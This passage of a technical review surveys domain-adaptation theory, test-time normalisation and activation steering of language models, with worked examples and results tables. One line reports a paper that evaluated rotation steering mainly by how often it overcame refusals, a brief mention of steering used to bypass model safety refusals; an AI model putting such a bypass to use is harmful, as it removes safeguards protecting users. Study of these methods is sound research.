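Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one domain than on the other, and $d$ is the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers of the kind being considered. (Many papers write $\frac12 d$ because they define $d$ as twice this difference.) The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier can achieve.

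To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda^*$. Whenever $h$ makes a mistake on the target, either $h^*$ makes the same mistake or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most $d$ higher than on the source. Whenever they disagree on the source, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

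Alignment methods train a network to make the first two terms small and usually ignore $\lambda^*$, which nobody can measure without target labels. But $\lambda^*$ depends on the features, so alignment can change it. In the example, with classifiers that use a single threshold, matching the whole distribution reduces $d$ from about 0.40 to zero but raises $\lambda^*$ from about 1% to 40%. Matching only the mean raises both terms, $d$ to 0.60 and $\lambda^*$ to about 9%.

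*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment fails completely even though the class proportions are equal. The source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. The target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns everything between −0.5 and 1.5 to class 1 makes no mistakes in either domain.

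Adding 1 to the source values and subtracting 1 from the target values spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so every statistic matches. But class 1 is the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any label a classifier gives a value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the classifier's two error rates always add up to 100%, and one that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

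This alignment shifts the target by the difference of means. That shift is also the optimal transport map between these two distributions, so the map that moves activations the least can match each class to the wrong class.

### Why perfect alignment forces errors

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for domains with different class proportions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If $D_Y$ is this distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and $D_Z$ is the distance between their features, then whenever $D_Y\ge D_Z$,

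$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\,(D_Y-D_Z)^2$$

Aligning the features more closely makes $D_Z$ smaller, which raises the minimum total error. This happens because a classifier's predictions can't differ between the domains by more than its features do. If the features match, the classifier predicts each class equally often in both domains, even though the true proportions differ.

For proportions of 50% and 90%, $D_Y^2$ is 0.147, so perfectly aligned features give a total error of at least 7.3%. With two classes, simple counting gives a much stronger bound. If the classifier assigns the same share $q$ of examples in each domain to the +1 class, it must get at least $|q-0.5|$ of the source and $|q-0.9|$ of the target wrong, and these add up to at least 40%. The theorem's lower bound can even be zero when the classifier fails, as in the counterexample above, where the class proportions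 are equal but the errors add up to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether this problem occurs in real networks by training digit classifiers across three collections, two of handwritten digits and one of house numbers. Their alignment method trains a second network to guess which domain an image comes from, while the classifier learns features that make this guess harder. On all four pairs of collections, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than 10 iterations and then slowly declined, even though source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theorem, since the digits occur in different proportions in the three collections, but this experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

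### Aligning each class separately

In the example, the fix is to reweight the source to match the target's class proportions before comparing the means. If each example from the +1 class counts 1.8 times and each from the other class 0.2 times, the source mean becomes 0.8, the same as the target mean, so no correction is needed.

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) added this reweighting to existing alignment methods. They aim to match the distribution of features within each class, so that dogs have the same feature distribution in both domains even if dogs are more common in one. They prove that if these distributions match, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the classifier's error rate on its worst source class.

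The weights depend on the target's class proportions, which are unknown because the target has no labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time on each class of a balanced source and assigns 74% of the target to the +1 class. If the true share of +1 examples in the target is $p$, then $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.74$, so $p$ is 90%.

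This correction requires the classifier to be as accurate on each class in the target as in the source. If its accuracy drops to 60% on the target, it assigns 58% of the examples to the +1 class, and the same equation estimates that class's share as 63% instead of the true 90%. The estimate is therefore least reliable before the features are aligned, which is when the method most depends on it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update the weights after every pass through the data, but have no proof that the weights converge to the true values.

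They tested the method on the original datasets and on skewed versions, which keep only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. VisDA goes from synthetic to real images, and Office-Home contains everyday objects in several visual styles. The table gives accuracy on the target:

| Dataset | No adaptation | Ordinary alignment | Reweighted, estimated proportions | Reweighted, true proportions |
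|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, original | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, skewed | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, skewed | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On VisDA, skewing the class proportions removes most of the benefit of ordinary alignment, and reweighting with estimated proportions restores much of it. Across 100 artificial digit tasks, the reweighted version beat the ordinary one every time, and by a wider margin when the class proportions differed more between domains. Each accuracy in the table is the best reached on the target data at any point in training. Finding that point requires target labels, so these accuracies are higher than a user without those labels could expect.

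Another response is to require less than a full match. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that requiring identical feature distributions is often far too strict. A weaker requirement is that target examples fall among the source examples, in any proportions. The target in the first example already meets this requirement without alignment. But the weaker requirement doesn't solve Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, where the two domains start out completely separate and an alignment that brings them together can still swap the classes. Every method without target labels has to assume something about how the classes correspond.

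### Batches with only one class

Test-time adaptation, which here means recomputing the batch normalisation statistics on each batch of test images, can show the class-proportion problem in its simplest form. The adaptation helps when the batch is a fair sample of a new domain. But a camera pointed at a motorway may record a hundred cars in a row, and the statistics then reflect the excess of cars as well as the new domain.

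In the one-channel example, replacing the mean with that of a large batch gives an error rate of 0.6% when the batch is balanced, 4.7% when 70% of it belongs to one class, and 50% when all of it does. In the last case, subtracting the batch mean centres the class on the boundary.

*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested this by comparing batches that contain all classes with batches that contain only one. On one-class batches, accuracy fell far below that of the unadapted network. The same thing happened with ultrasound images from the original domain when only the class proportions changed. Those images had no domain shift to correct, so the adaptation itself caused the drop.

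*TTN* (2023) sorted the test images by class, so that most batches contained only one class, and found higher error rates with larger batches. The paper's explanation is that larger batches have more skewed statistics. That seems incomplete, since a sorted batch of 10 images usually contains only one class, just as a sorted batch of 200 does.

The remedies resemble those for alignment. *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each class, which again requires guessing the class of every test image. A different architecture can avoid the guess. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) found that networks with group or layer normalisation are less sensitive to unbalanced classes, which makes sense because these layers normalise each image separately. Balancing the batches isn't a complete solution either, because without target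 labels, as *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) points out, nothing guarantees that new batch statistics correct the shift.

### Averages in steering

The theorems above are about classification error and do not by themselves bound anything in steering. They assume every input has a correct class and that one classifier has to work in two domains. Steering is supposed to change what the model does, and there is usually no single correct output to compare the model's output with. Transformers also normalise each token separately, so other texts in a batch don't affect the result.

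The connection to steering is an analogy. Steering with a difference of means adds the same vector to every activation, but later layers respond differently depending on the rest of the input. If steering raises the score of the wanted answer by 2 points on six questions and lowers it by 1 point on the other four, the average rises by 0.8 points even though the score fell on 40% of the questions.

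In 2024, Tan and colleagues provided the first broad evidence that steering can be unreliable, using contrastive activation addition on many multiple-choice datasets. According to the summary in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), steering worked well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others. Even where the average effect was positive, steering often had a negligible or opposite effect on individual questions. Changing the prompt could also weaken a vector's effect. Results depended heavily on the dataset, which suggests that we might be able to predict how well a vector will work from the examples used to build it.

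To measure steerability, Tan and colleagues subtract the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one, and average this difference over the test questions at each steering strength. They then fit a straight line to the averages. Steerability is the slope of this line, or how quickly the average difference grows as steering gets stronger. A question is anti-steerable if its own slope is negative.

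### Predicting which behaviours respond

Braun looked for predictors in the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other prompts. Two properties of the training activations predicted both a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable questions:

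- **Agreement** is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. It is high when all the pairs differ in roughly the same direction.
- **Separation** is the distance between the two sets of activations along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

More training pairs are unlikely to make steering work for a behaviour with low agreement. Most vectors computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Different prompts didn't help much either. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well, and they succeeded and failed on much the same datasets.

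Braun also found other directions that separate the two sets completely, even for behaviours that respond badly to steering. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the directions. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, and with so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even random ones.

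Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|^2}{\text{tr}\,\Sigma_++\text{tr}\,\Sigma_-}$$

which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two sets. The table gives the range across the six models of each predictor's correlation with steerability:

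| Predictor | Correlation with steerability |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 |
| Agreement of individual differences | 0.63–0.82 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily random projections separate the two sets) | 0.47–0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16–0.39 |

The signal-to-noise ratio still had a correlation of 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset, and the same after they controlled for the layer. The first result shows that the ratio helps to compare layers within the same dataset, not just to identify easy datasets.

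The two best predictors measure nearly the same thing, so their success is closer to one finding than to two. Let $S$ be the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the paired differences. If that variance is spread over many directions, the average agreement is roughly $\sqrt{S/(1+S)}$, which is 0.71 for $S=1$ and 0.30 for $S=0.1$. The signal-to-noise ratio differs from $S$ only in using the variance within the two sets instead of the variance of the differences.

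Vector length may explain some of the correlation, because a longer steering vector has a higher signal-to-noise ratio and also changes the activations more at the same steering strength. Braun saw larger activation differences in the more steerable datasets, which fits this explanation. But agreement, which is measured by cosine and so doesn't depend on the vector's length, predicts steerability almost as well, so length can't explain all of the correlation.

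Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. In these activations, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means aligned with that direction. This is a plausible explanation for why the ratio works, but they didn't test whether raising the ratio improves steering. They also scored only multiple-choice answers, so their results don't cover fluency or free-form text.

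### When a vector for correct answers favours wrong ones

These predictors describe whole datasets and don't identify the questions on which steering will go wrong. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that the outcome depends on which answer the model already prefers. They built a steering vector from the average difference between correct and wrong answers, and added it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. Whichever answer the model initially preferred gained more from the vector, whether that answer was correct or wrong.

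The vector thus seems to work, at least in part, by strengthening the model's existing preferences rather than by making the model more accurate. The average probability of a correct answer could hide this. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% on four fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest, and steering raises the odds of the preferred answer to the power of 1.5. The probabilities become 78% and 22%, so the average rises from 62% to 67% even though a fifth of the questions get worse.

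Yu and colleagues found further support for this interpretation when they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which of the two was more likely under the model. On a set of science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B then gave its highest score to the correct answer 78.0% of the time, although its training data contained no correct answers. A probe can therefore appear to detect correctness when it detects the model's confidence.

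The reversal in steering is less well established. Yu and colleagues report it for one model and two datasets. They measure changes in the probabilities of given answers, not in generated text. If the reversal holds more widely, a vector meant to increase correctness would be most likely to reduce it on the questions where the model most needs correcting.

### Making the push depend on the input

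LEACE and CHaRS already adapt the push to each activation. COBRAS, from *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, does so too, and also decides whether to steer at all:

1. It treats activations as points on a sphere, so steering changes their direction but not their length.
2. It moves the activation towards examples with the wanted behaviour and away from the others, with weights that depend on how close they are and on a transport plan between the two sets.
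3. It reduces the push if the activation already points along the difference of means. At the paper's setting, the strength factor is 0.98 at a cosine of −0.1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.02 at 0.1, so this works almost like a switch.
4. It reduces the push or turns it off if the prompt is unlike the examples used to fit the method. This step is the support gate.

The support gate scores how far the last token of the prompt lies from the fitted examples and compares the score with those of familiar prompts. If a share $r$ of the familiar prompts have a lower score, the gate multiplies the strength by

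$$g=\min\Big\{1,\frac{1-r}{1-p}\Big\}$$

With $p=0.7$, a prompt more unusual than 85% of the familiar ones gets half the push, and a prompt more unusual than all of them gets none. The method calculates $g$ once per prompt and uses it for the whole reply.

In the ablations on Llama-3.1-8B, adapting the strength mattered much more than adapting the direction. The ablations used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. Giving all examples equal weight in step 2 lowered the score only from 63.6% to 62.9%, which is within the variation between runs. With equal weights, the push is close to an ordinary difference of means that preserves the activation's length. Removing step 3 lowered the score to 34.3%, or to 50.4% when the average push was held constant, mainly because the answers became less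 informative.

The paper also tests a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It measures the distance to the 32nd-nearest example of the unwanted behaviour and turns steering off when that distance exceeds a certain radius. The table shows results for this gate on Llama-3.1-8B with contrastive activation addition, COBRAS, and ODESteer and SphericalSteer, two older methods that also adapt to the activation. All four were fitted on TruthfulQA. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so steering for truthfulness should ideally leave scores on both unchanged.

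| Method | TruthfulQA, no gate | TruthfulQA, gate | GSM8K, no gate | GSM8K, gate | MMLU, no gate | MMLU, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | – | 48.7% | – | 61.6% | – |
| Contrastive activation addition | 61.0% | 58.6% | 15.8% | 48.9% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 58.2% | 20.4% | 49.5% | 60.4% | 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 47.3% | 45.5% | 61.6% |
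| COBRAS | 68.1% | 63.6% | 1.3% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 61.6% |

Without a gate, all four methods badly reduce the model's accuracy on math, and adapting the push to the activation doesn't prevent this. COBRAS and SphericalSteer do the most harm. Adding the gate restores nearly all of the lost accuracy but lowers TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

However, GSM8K and MMLU may be easy to recognise as unfamiliar, because their prompts include five worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts don't. Two sets of trivia questions are a harder test because they use the same instruction as TruthfulQA. On Llama-3.1-8B, the support gate with $p=0.7$ reduced the average push to 7% of full strength on GSM8K and to zero on MMLU, but only to 50% and 30% on the trivia sets. So the gate responds at least partly to the format of the prompt.

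The simpler gate is also sensitive to its radius, which is a percentile of the distances between the fitted examples. Raising the radius from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile cut COBRAS's GSM8K accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B from 47.5% to 11.6%. With the support gate, accuracy fell more gradually, from 49.7% to 43.6% as $p$ rose from 0.6 to 0.9. The support gate's reference scores come from whole prompts, like the inputs it receives, whereas the simpler gate's radius comes from questions with answers attached.

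Both gates measure only whether an input is familiar. The questions on which Yu and colleagues' vector pushed toward the wrong answer came from the same datasets as the rest, so a gate would probably still apply the vector at full strength. Reversing the vector on those questions would require knowing the correct answer, just as aligning two domains class by class requires labels for the target domain.

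## Why does a strong push break text, and what limits it?

A strong push breaks text partly because it makes the next word depend less on the text so far and more on the steering vector, until the model repeats a few words. It also creates activations that the later layers never received in training, and moving these back towards ordinary activations makes the text more fluent. Style transfer can overdo a style too, but its best-known methods either check the finished picture or train the network that draws it. Steering usually does neither, so the main safeguard is to limit the strength of the push.

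### What happens after the edit

The Gatys method changes a picture's pixels and measures the picture's statistics after every change. It can't produce activations that no real picture could produce, so if the target statistics require them, it ends with a picture that only partly matches the target.

AdaIN edits the activations directly, but Huang and Belongie trained its decoder on edited activations. They ran each finished picture through VGG again and penalised the decoder if the picture's activations differed from the edited ones, or if the means and standard deviations of those activations differed from the painting's. The decoder therefore learned to draw sensible pictures from activations that no photograph produces.

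The later layers of a language model were trained only on the activations that the earlier layers normally produce, and steering gives them different ones. Steering also includes no step that measures whether the resulting text has the intended property.

Later layers don't always fail on altered features they weren't trained on, though. Whitening and colouring transfer uses decoders that Li, Fang and colleagues trained only to reproduce ordinary pictures, yet it got three times as many votes as AdaIN in the user study of six methods.

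Language models also seem to repair some of the damage. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and tracked how their lengths changed from layer to layer. Real activations usually got longer, while artificial ones often got shorter. At the best layer, this difference alone separated them with a score of 0.965 to 0.997 in three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Artificial activations can therefore match the mean and covariance of real ones and still be easy to recognise.

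After several more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. But length is weak evidence of recovery, because an activation can have a normal length and the wrong content.

A different design might help later layers tolerate a strong push. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, so they can discard unusual parts of a push. As steering got stronger, this model lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and it reached a higher peak concept score (about 0.23 versus 0.18).

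### Too much style in a picture

Applying a style too strongly bends straight lines, covers faces in brushstrokes and eventually hides the scene. With the Gatys method, users can lower the style weight, but then have to run the search again. AdaIN lets users apply the map only partway before decoding, without retraining.

Both controls weaken the style everywhere at once. This isn't enough when the style image is also a photograph and the result has to look like one, because even a mild style can bend a window frame. In *Deep Photo Style Transfer* (2017), Luan and colleagues added a structural constraint to the Gatys method. Within each small patch, the new colours must be close to an affine function of the old ones, so two pixels that had the same colour must end up with nearly the same colour. A grey wall can turn orange to match a sunset, but its edge can't become wavy, because that would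 give different colours to pixels that used to match.

The constraint has its own weight. Setting it too low leaves the distortions in place, and setting it too high makes the style look only half transferred.

Luan and colleagues also labelled the regions of both photographs, so that sky takes its style from sky and buildings take theirs from buildings. Without the labels, the method matches statistics over the whole picture, and the texture of lit windows can end up in the clouds. Some domain adaptation methods address the same problem by aligning each class separately.

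The structural constraint uses the original photograph's colours to determine where the edges should be. Steering has no established equivalent, since an unsteered reply doesn't show which parts of the steered reply should stay the same.

### What more strength does to the next word

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens as a difference-of-means vector gets stronger. They began with a simplified language model that turns each context into a vector and converts that vector directly into word scores, with no layers in between. If a token $z$ has probability $p(z)$ before steering, their assumptions give it this probability at strength $\alpha$:

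$$p_\alpha(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the token's average log probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Suppose only three words can come next:

| Word | $M$ | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 90% | 51% | 9% | 0% |
| happy | 2 | 9% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
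| ecstatic | 3 | 1% | 11% | 41% | 86% |

As the push gets stronger, the probability of "happy" first rises and then falls. A word's probability rises as long as its $M$ is above the average for the words the model would now choose, and falls once that average overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token follows this pattern and that tokens belonging to the concept peak later than others. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. Between the earlier and later peaks there is a useful range of strengths, where unrelated words are already becoming less likely but the model still has several suitable ones to choose from.

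They then steered eleven real models towards concepts such as joy. Of the eight most likely tokens at a strength of 200, most had probabilities that rose and then fell as the strength increased, while a few kept rising. In most cases, the share of replies showing the concept followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

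Cross-entropy, the average prediction error on ordinary text, formed a U around zero strength in all the models. The bottom of the U is flat because a well-trained model is already close to its lowest error, so a small change in either direction raises the error only slightly. Near zero, the increase grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a weak push quadruples the increase.

At very high strengths, the error stops rising. The normalisation before the output layer divides by the activation's length, so once the steering vector is much longer than the rest of the activation, only its direction matters. The model then makes the same prediction whatever the prompt. With the joy vector, the most likely words at strength 200 included "happiness" and "ecstatic".

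Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which this collapse begins, then searching only below it and capping the rise in cross-entropy. The peak's position depends on the prompt, so one fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

### Stopping at full transport

The formula for adding a vector accepts any strength. Many methods also scale the vector to length 1, so the effect of a strength such as 8 can only be found by trying it. A transport map has a natural stopping point, because the mixture $(1-\lambda)a+\lambda T(a)$ reaches the target statistics at $\lambda=1$. An unscaled difference of means also has a natural stopping point at strength 1, but it matches only the target mean.

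Raising $\lambda$ above 1 does more harm when the map rescales activations than when it only shifts them. If the map multiplies distances from the mean by $\omega$, the mixture multiplies them by $1-\lambda+\lambda\omega$. With $\omega=0.5$, this factor is 0.5 at full transport ($\lambda=1$), zero at $\lambda=2$ and −0.5 at $\lambda=3$. Every activation in the channel therefore gets the same value at $\lambda=2$, and their order is reversed at $\lambda=3$. A shift has $\omega=1$, so it leaves these distances unchanged at any $\lambda$.

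Rodríguez and colleagues tested where steering should stop by pushing Gemma-2-2B towards seven concepts at different strengths. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, in 87% of sentences for the median concept. At higher strengths, the concept appeared less often and the text quickly got worse. With a mean shift on the same layers, the concept appeared most often at about 2.5, so matching the mean exactly doesn't necessarily maximize how often a concept appears. An older method that adds a vector to the attention outputs needed a strength of about 5 for a similar result, and a different strength to reduce toxicity.

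The same pattern appeared in image generators. In SDXL, full transport raised the share of pictures in the wanted style from about 12% to 95%, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original description. The older method worked best at strength 2 in SDXL and 1 in FLUX, another generator. Its pictures exaggerated the style and distorted the scene, as happens when a style loss is weighted too heavily. This last comparison is based on looking at examples.

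A limit on $\lambda$ doesn't protect against unusual inputs. Suppose the source values in a channel ran from −2 to 2, and the fitted map is $T(a)=2a+1$. A value of 10 would become 21, far from anything in the data. When Linear-AcT is used to reduce a behaviour, it leaves values outside the source range unchanged. In this case the target distribution is usually wider than the source, so the map stretches distances and enlarges errors. Limiting the map to the source range creates a jump at the edge, where 2 becomes 5 but 2.1 stays at 2.1. Rodríguez and colleagues drop this limit when inducing a concept.

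*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses a limit that also works for ordinary vectors. It measures how far the steered activation extends along the steering direction and clamps that to a fixed range. As with AdaIN, the result then depends on where the activation ends up, so an activation that already has plenty of the property gets little more.

### Does each steered token make the next one worse?

AdaIN's decoder produces an image in one pass, but a language model takes 300 passes to write a 300-token reply, and each pass depends on the earlier ones. If each steered token had a 1% chance of breaking the text beyond recovery, only about 5% of these replies would reach the end intact.

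An edit can affect later tokens in two ways. It changes the keys and values that the model stores for each edited token and uses when attention looks back from later tokens. It can also change which tokens the model generates, and these become input for the next steps. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of steering at every step compound, and instead edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt.

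*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measured the first route separately. At paragraph breaks, the method adds a vector equal in length to the activation, to stop a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, from rechecking its work. Vitenko ran the same 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Right after a steered break, steering changed the next token's probability by a median factor of 793. Everywhere else the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors were between 0.8 and 1.2.

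The stored edits therefore had almost no effect in this test, but only about 1% of the tokens came right after an edit, and steering every token could give a different result. Both runs also used the same words, so the test doesn't measure the second route. That route can matter a lot, since the steered model switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers on hard competition problems.

Finlayson and colleagues give a clearer example of an edit that outlasts the steering. They pushed only the first token of a reply strongly toward refusal, and Llama 3 8B Instruct then declined to explain why the sky is blue. The activations of the later, unsteered tokens also looked like those of a refusal. This test doesn't separate the two routes, but a reply that opens like a refusal normally continues as one.

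Small faults can also add up over long conversations, as they did in the 20-turn test of difference-of-means steering by Xenos and colleagues.

### Recovering in mid-answer

Reading its own words can also help a model recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly correct explanation, even though the steering stayed on throughout.

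The experiment used 38 questions and thousands of steering directions from sparse autoencoders. McKenzie and colleagues set each direction's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Another language model then looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all stayed below 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 answers. With vectors built from contrasting Wikipedia texts, the rate in the 70B model was 3.6%, so the result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. The count excludes answers that drifted back to the question without comment.

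When McKenzie and colleagues varied the steering strength, recovery peaked slightly below their usual setting. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering turned the text into repetition.

Most restarts seem to happen because the model reads the off-topic text. When the 70B model received an off-topic beginning without steering, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. With steering on, it restarted in 2 to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of those. Steering therefore pushes the model off topic and also makes it harder for the model to recover.

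After a restart, the answer stayed on topic better, and the new words alone don't explain all of the improvement. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic beginning of the same length, it accounted for only about half of the gain. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%, but such an instruction would also work against steering that someone wants.

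### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. *Angular Steering* (2025) instead rotates the activation within a plane, leaving its components perpendicular to that plane unchanged, and argues that this keeps the text coherent.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested whether preserving an activation's length is what helps. In seven models, classifiers could detect sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness from an activation's direction, but did little better than chance when they used its length. Yet adding a vector and then restoring the original length gave similar results to ordinary addition.

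At high strengths, keeping the length fixed made things worse. To see what it does, take an activation of length 10, perpendicular to the steering direction, and turn it until its cosine with that direction is 0.7:

| Method | Length afterwards | Part along the steering direction | Original part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | 14.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Rotating | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Rotating, then lengthening by 20% | 12.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

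All three activations point in the same direction. At this cosine, lengthening by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the steering effect. The paper suggests that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. More specifically, the next layer normalises its input, so it adds the same update in all three cases. After a rotation, that update is large compared with the 7.1 units left of the original, whereas addition keeps the usual proportion between the update and the original.

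*Selective Steering* (2026), by contrast, reports that preserving the length is essential, especially in small models. It compared two versions of rotation, mainly by how often they overcame refusals, so the papers may disagree because they tested different methods and behaviours.

### Learning a path for the push

Flow-based methods replace the single push with several small ones and choose a new direction after each. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network called FLAS to do this from a written description of the concept. It takes three steps by default, and each token gets its own path.

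On Gemma-2-9B, three other methods, including the difference of means, collapsed as the strength rose, while FLAS kept its replies fluent and relevant. On the 2B model, FLAS scored 1.015 out of 2 overall with three steps and 0.837 with one, so the extra steps help.

These gains don't show that FLAS keeps activations near ordinary ones, because its training never measures that. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS to make the frozen model predict texts that show the concept, passing the error back through all the later layers. This training fits the edit to the later layers, whereas AdaIN trains the later network to handle the edit.

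The method's stability also depends on a training penalty for pushing different concepts in similar directions, which has nothing to do with ordinary activations. Without this penalty, fluency at the highest strength fell from about 0.85 to 0.2, even though the method still followed a path in several steps.

### Is leaving the usual distribution the cause?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt can produce. Weakly steered text is still fluent, so leaving the set of ordinary activations, those that prompts can produce, can't be enough to break text. The damage must depend on how far the activation goes, or in which direction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that text gets worse with distance from the ordinary set, without testing this.

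Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the best test in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, on a billion activations from ordinary text. To correct a steered activation, they mixed it half and half with random noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result looks more like an ordinary activation but keeps much of the push. They adapted this from an image-editing method that makes rough edits look realistic.

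The correction made text more fluent at the same concept strength when steering with sentiment, personality traits and sparse autoencoder features. It helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. It also helped more when the diffusion model was trained with more compute, which we wouldn't expect if the correction only weakened the push. These results are good evidence that unusual activations cause some of the damage to the text.

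*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a curved surface to a model's activations on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the surface gave more natural answers than steering in a straight line.

A strong push can also break text by narrowing the model's choice to a few words. This happens even in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has no later layers that could mishandle an unusual activation. A correction that kept the whole push would not fix this. Damage may also come from a small part of the steering vector that diverts attention from the tokens the model needs. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes that part and keeps over 95% of the steering effect.

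To avoid overshooting, Finlayson and colleagues find regions where the layers draw nearby activations together, and push each activation just far enough to reach the middle of the next region. When they steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese on web text, the model's top choice was still a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength and 18.7% for the plain difference of means. Tuning a fixed strength therefore accounted for most of the improvement. The experiment covered only the next token, so it doesn't show whether longer texts stay fluent.

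## Did statistics matching beat simple baselines in fair tests?

Statistics matching mostly did not beat simple baselines in fair tests. Matching means and covariances across domains made little difference on average, and sometimes made results worse, once researchers tuned ordinary training as carefully as the specialised methods. In domain adaptation, matching did raise accuracy, but a user without target labels can lose more accuracy by choosing the wrong settings than matching adds. Prompting was much better than difference-of-means steering at putting a chosen topic into a language model's replies in 2025, and refined versions of the steering vector were still behind prompting in October 2026.

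### Ordinary training catches up

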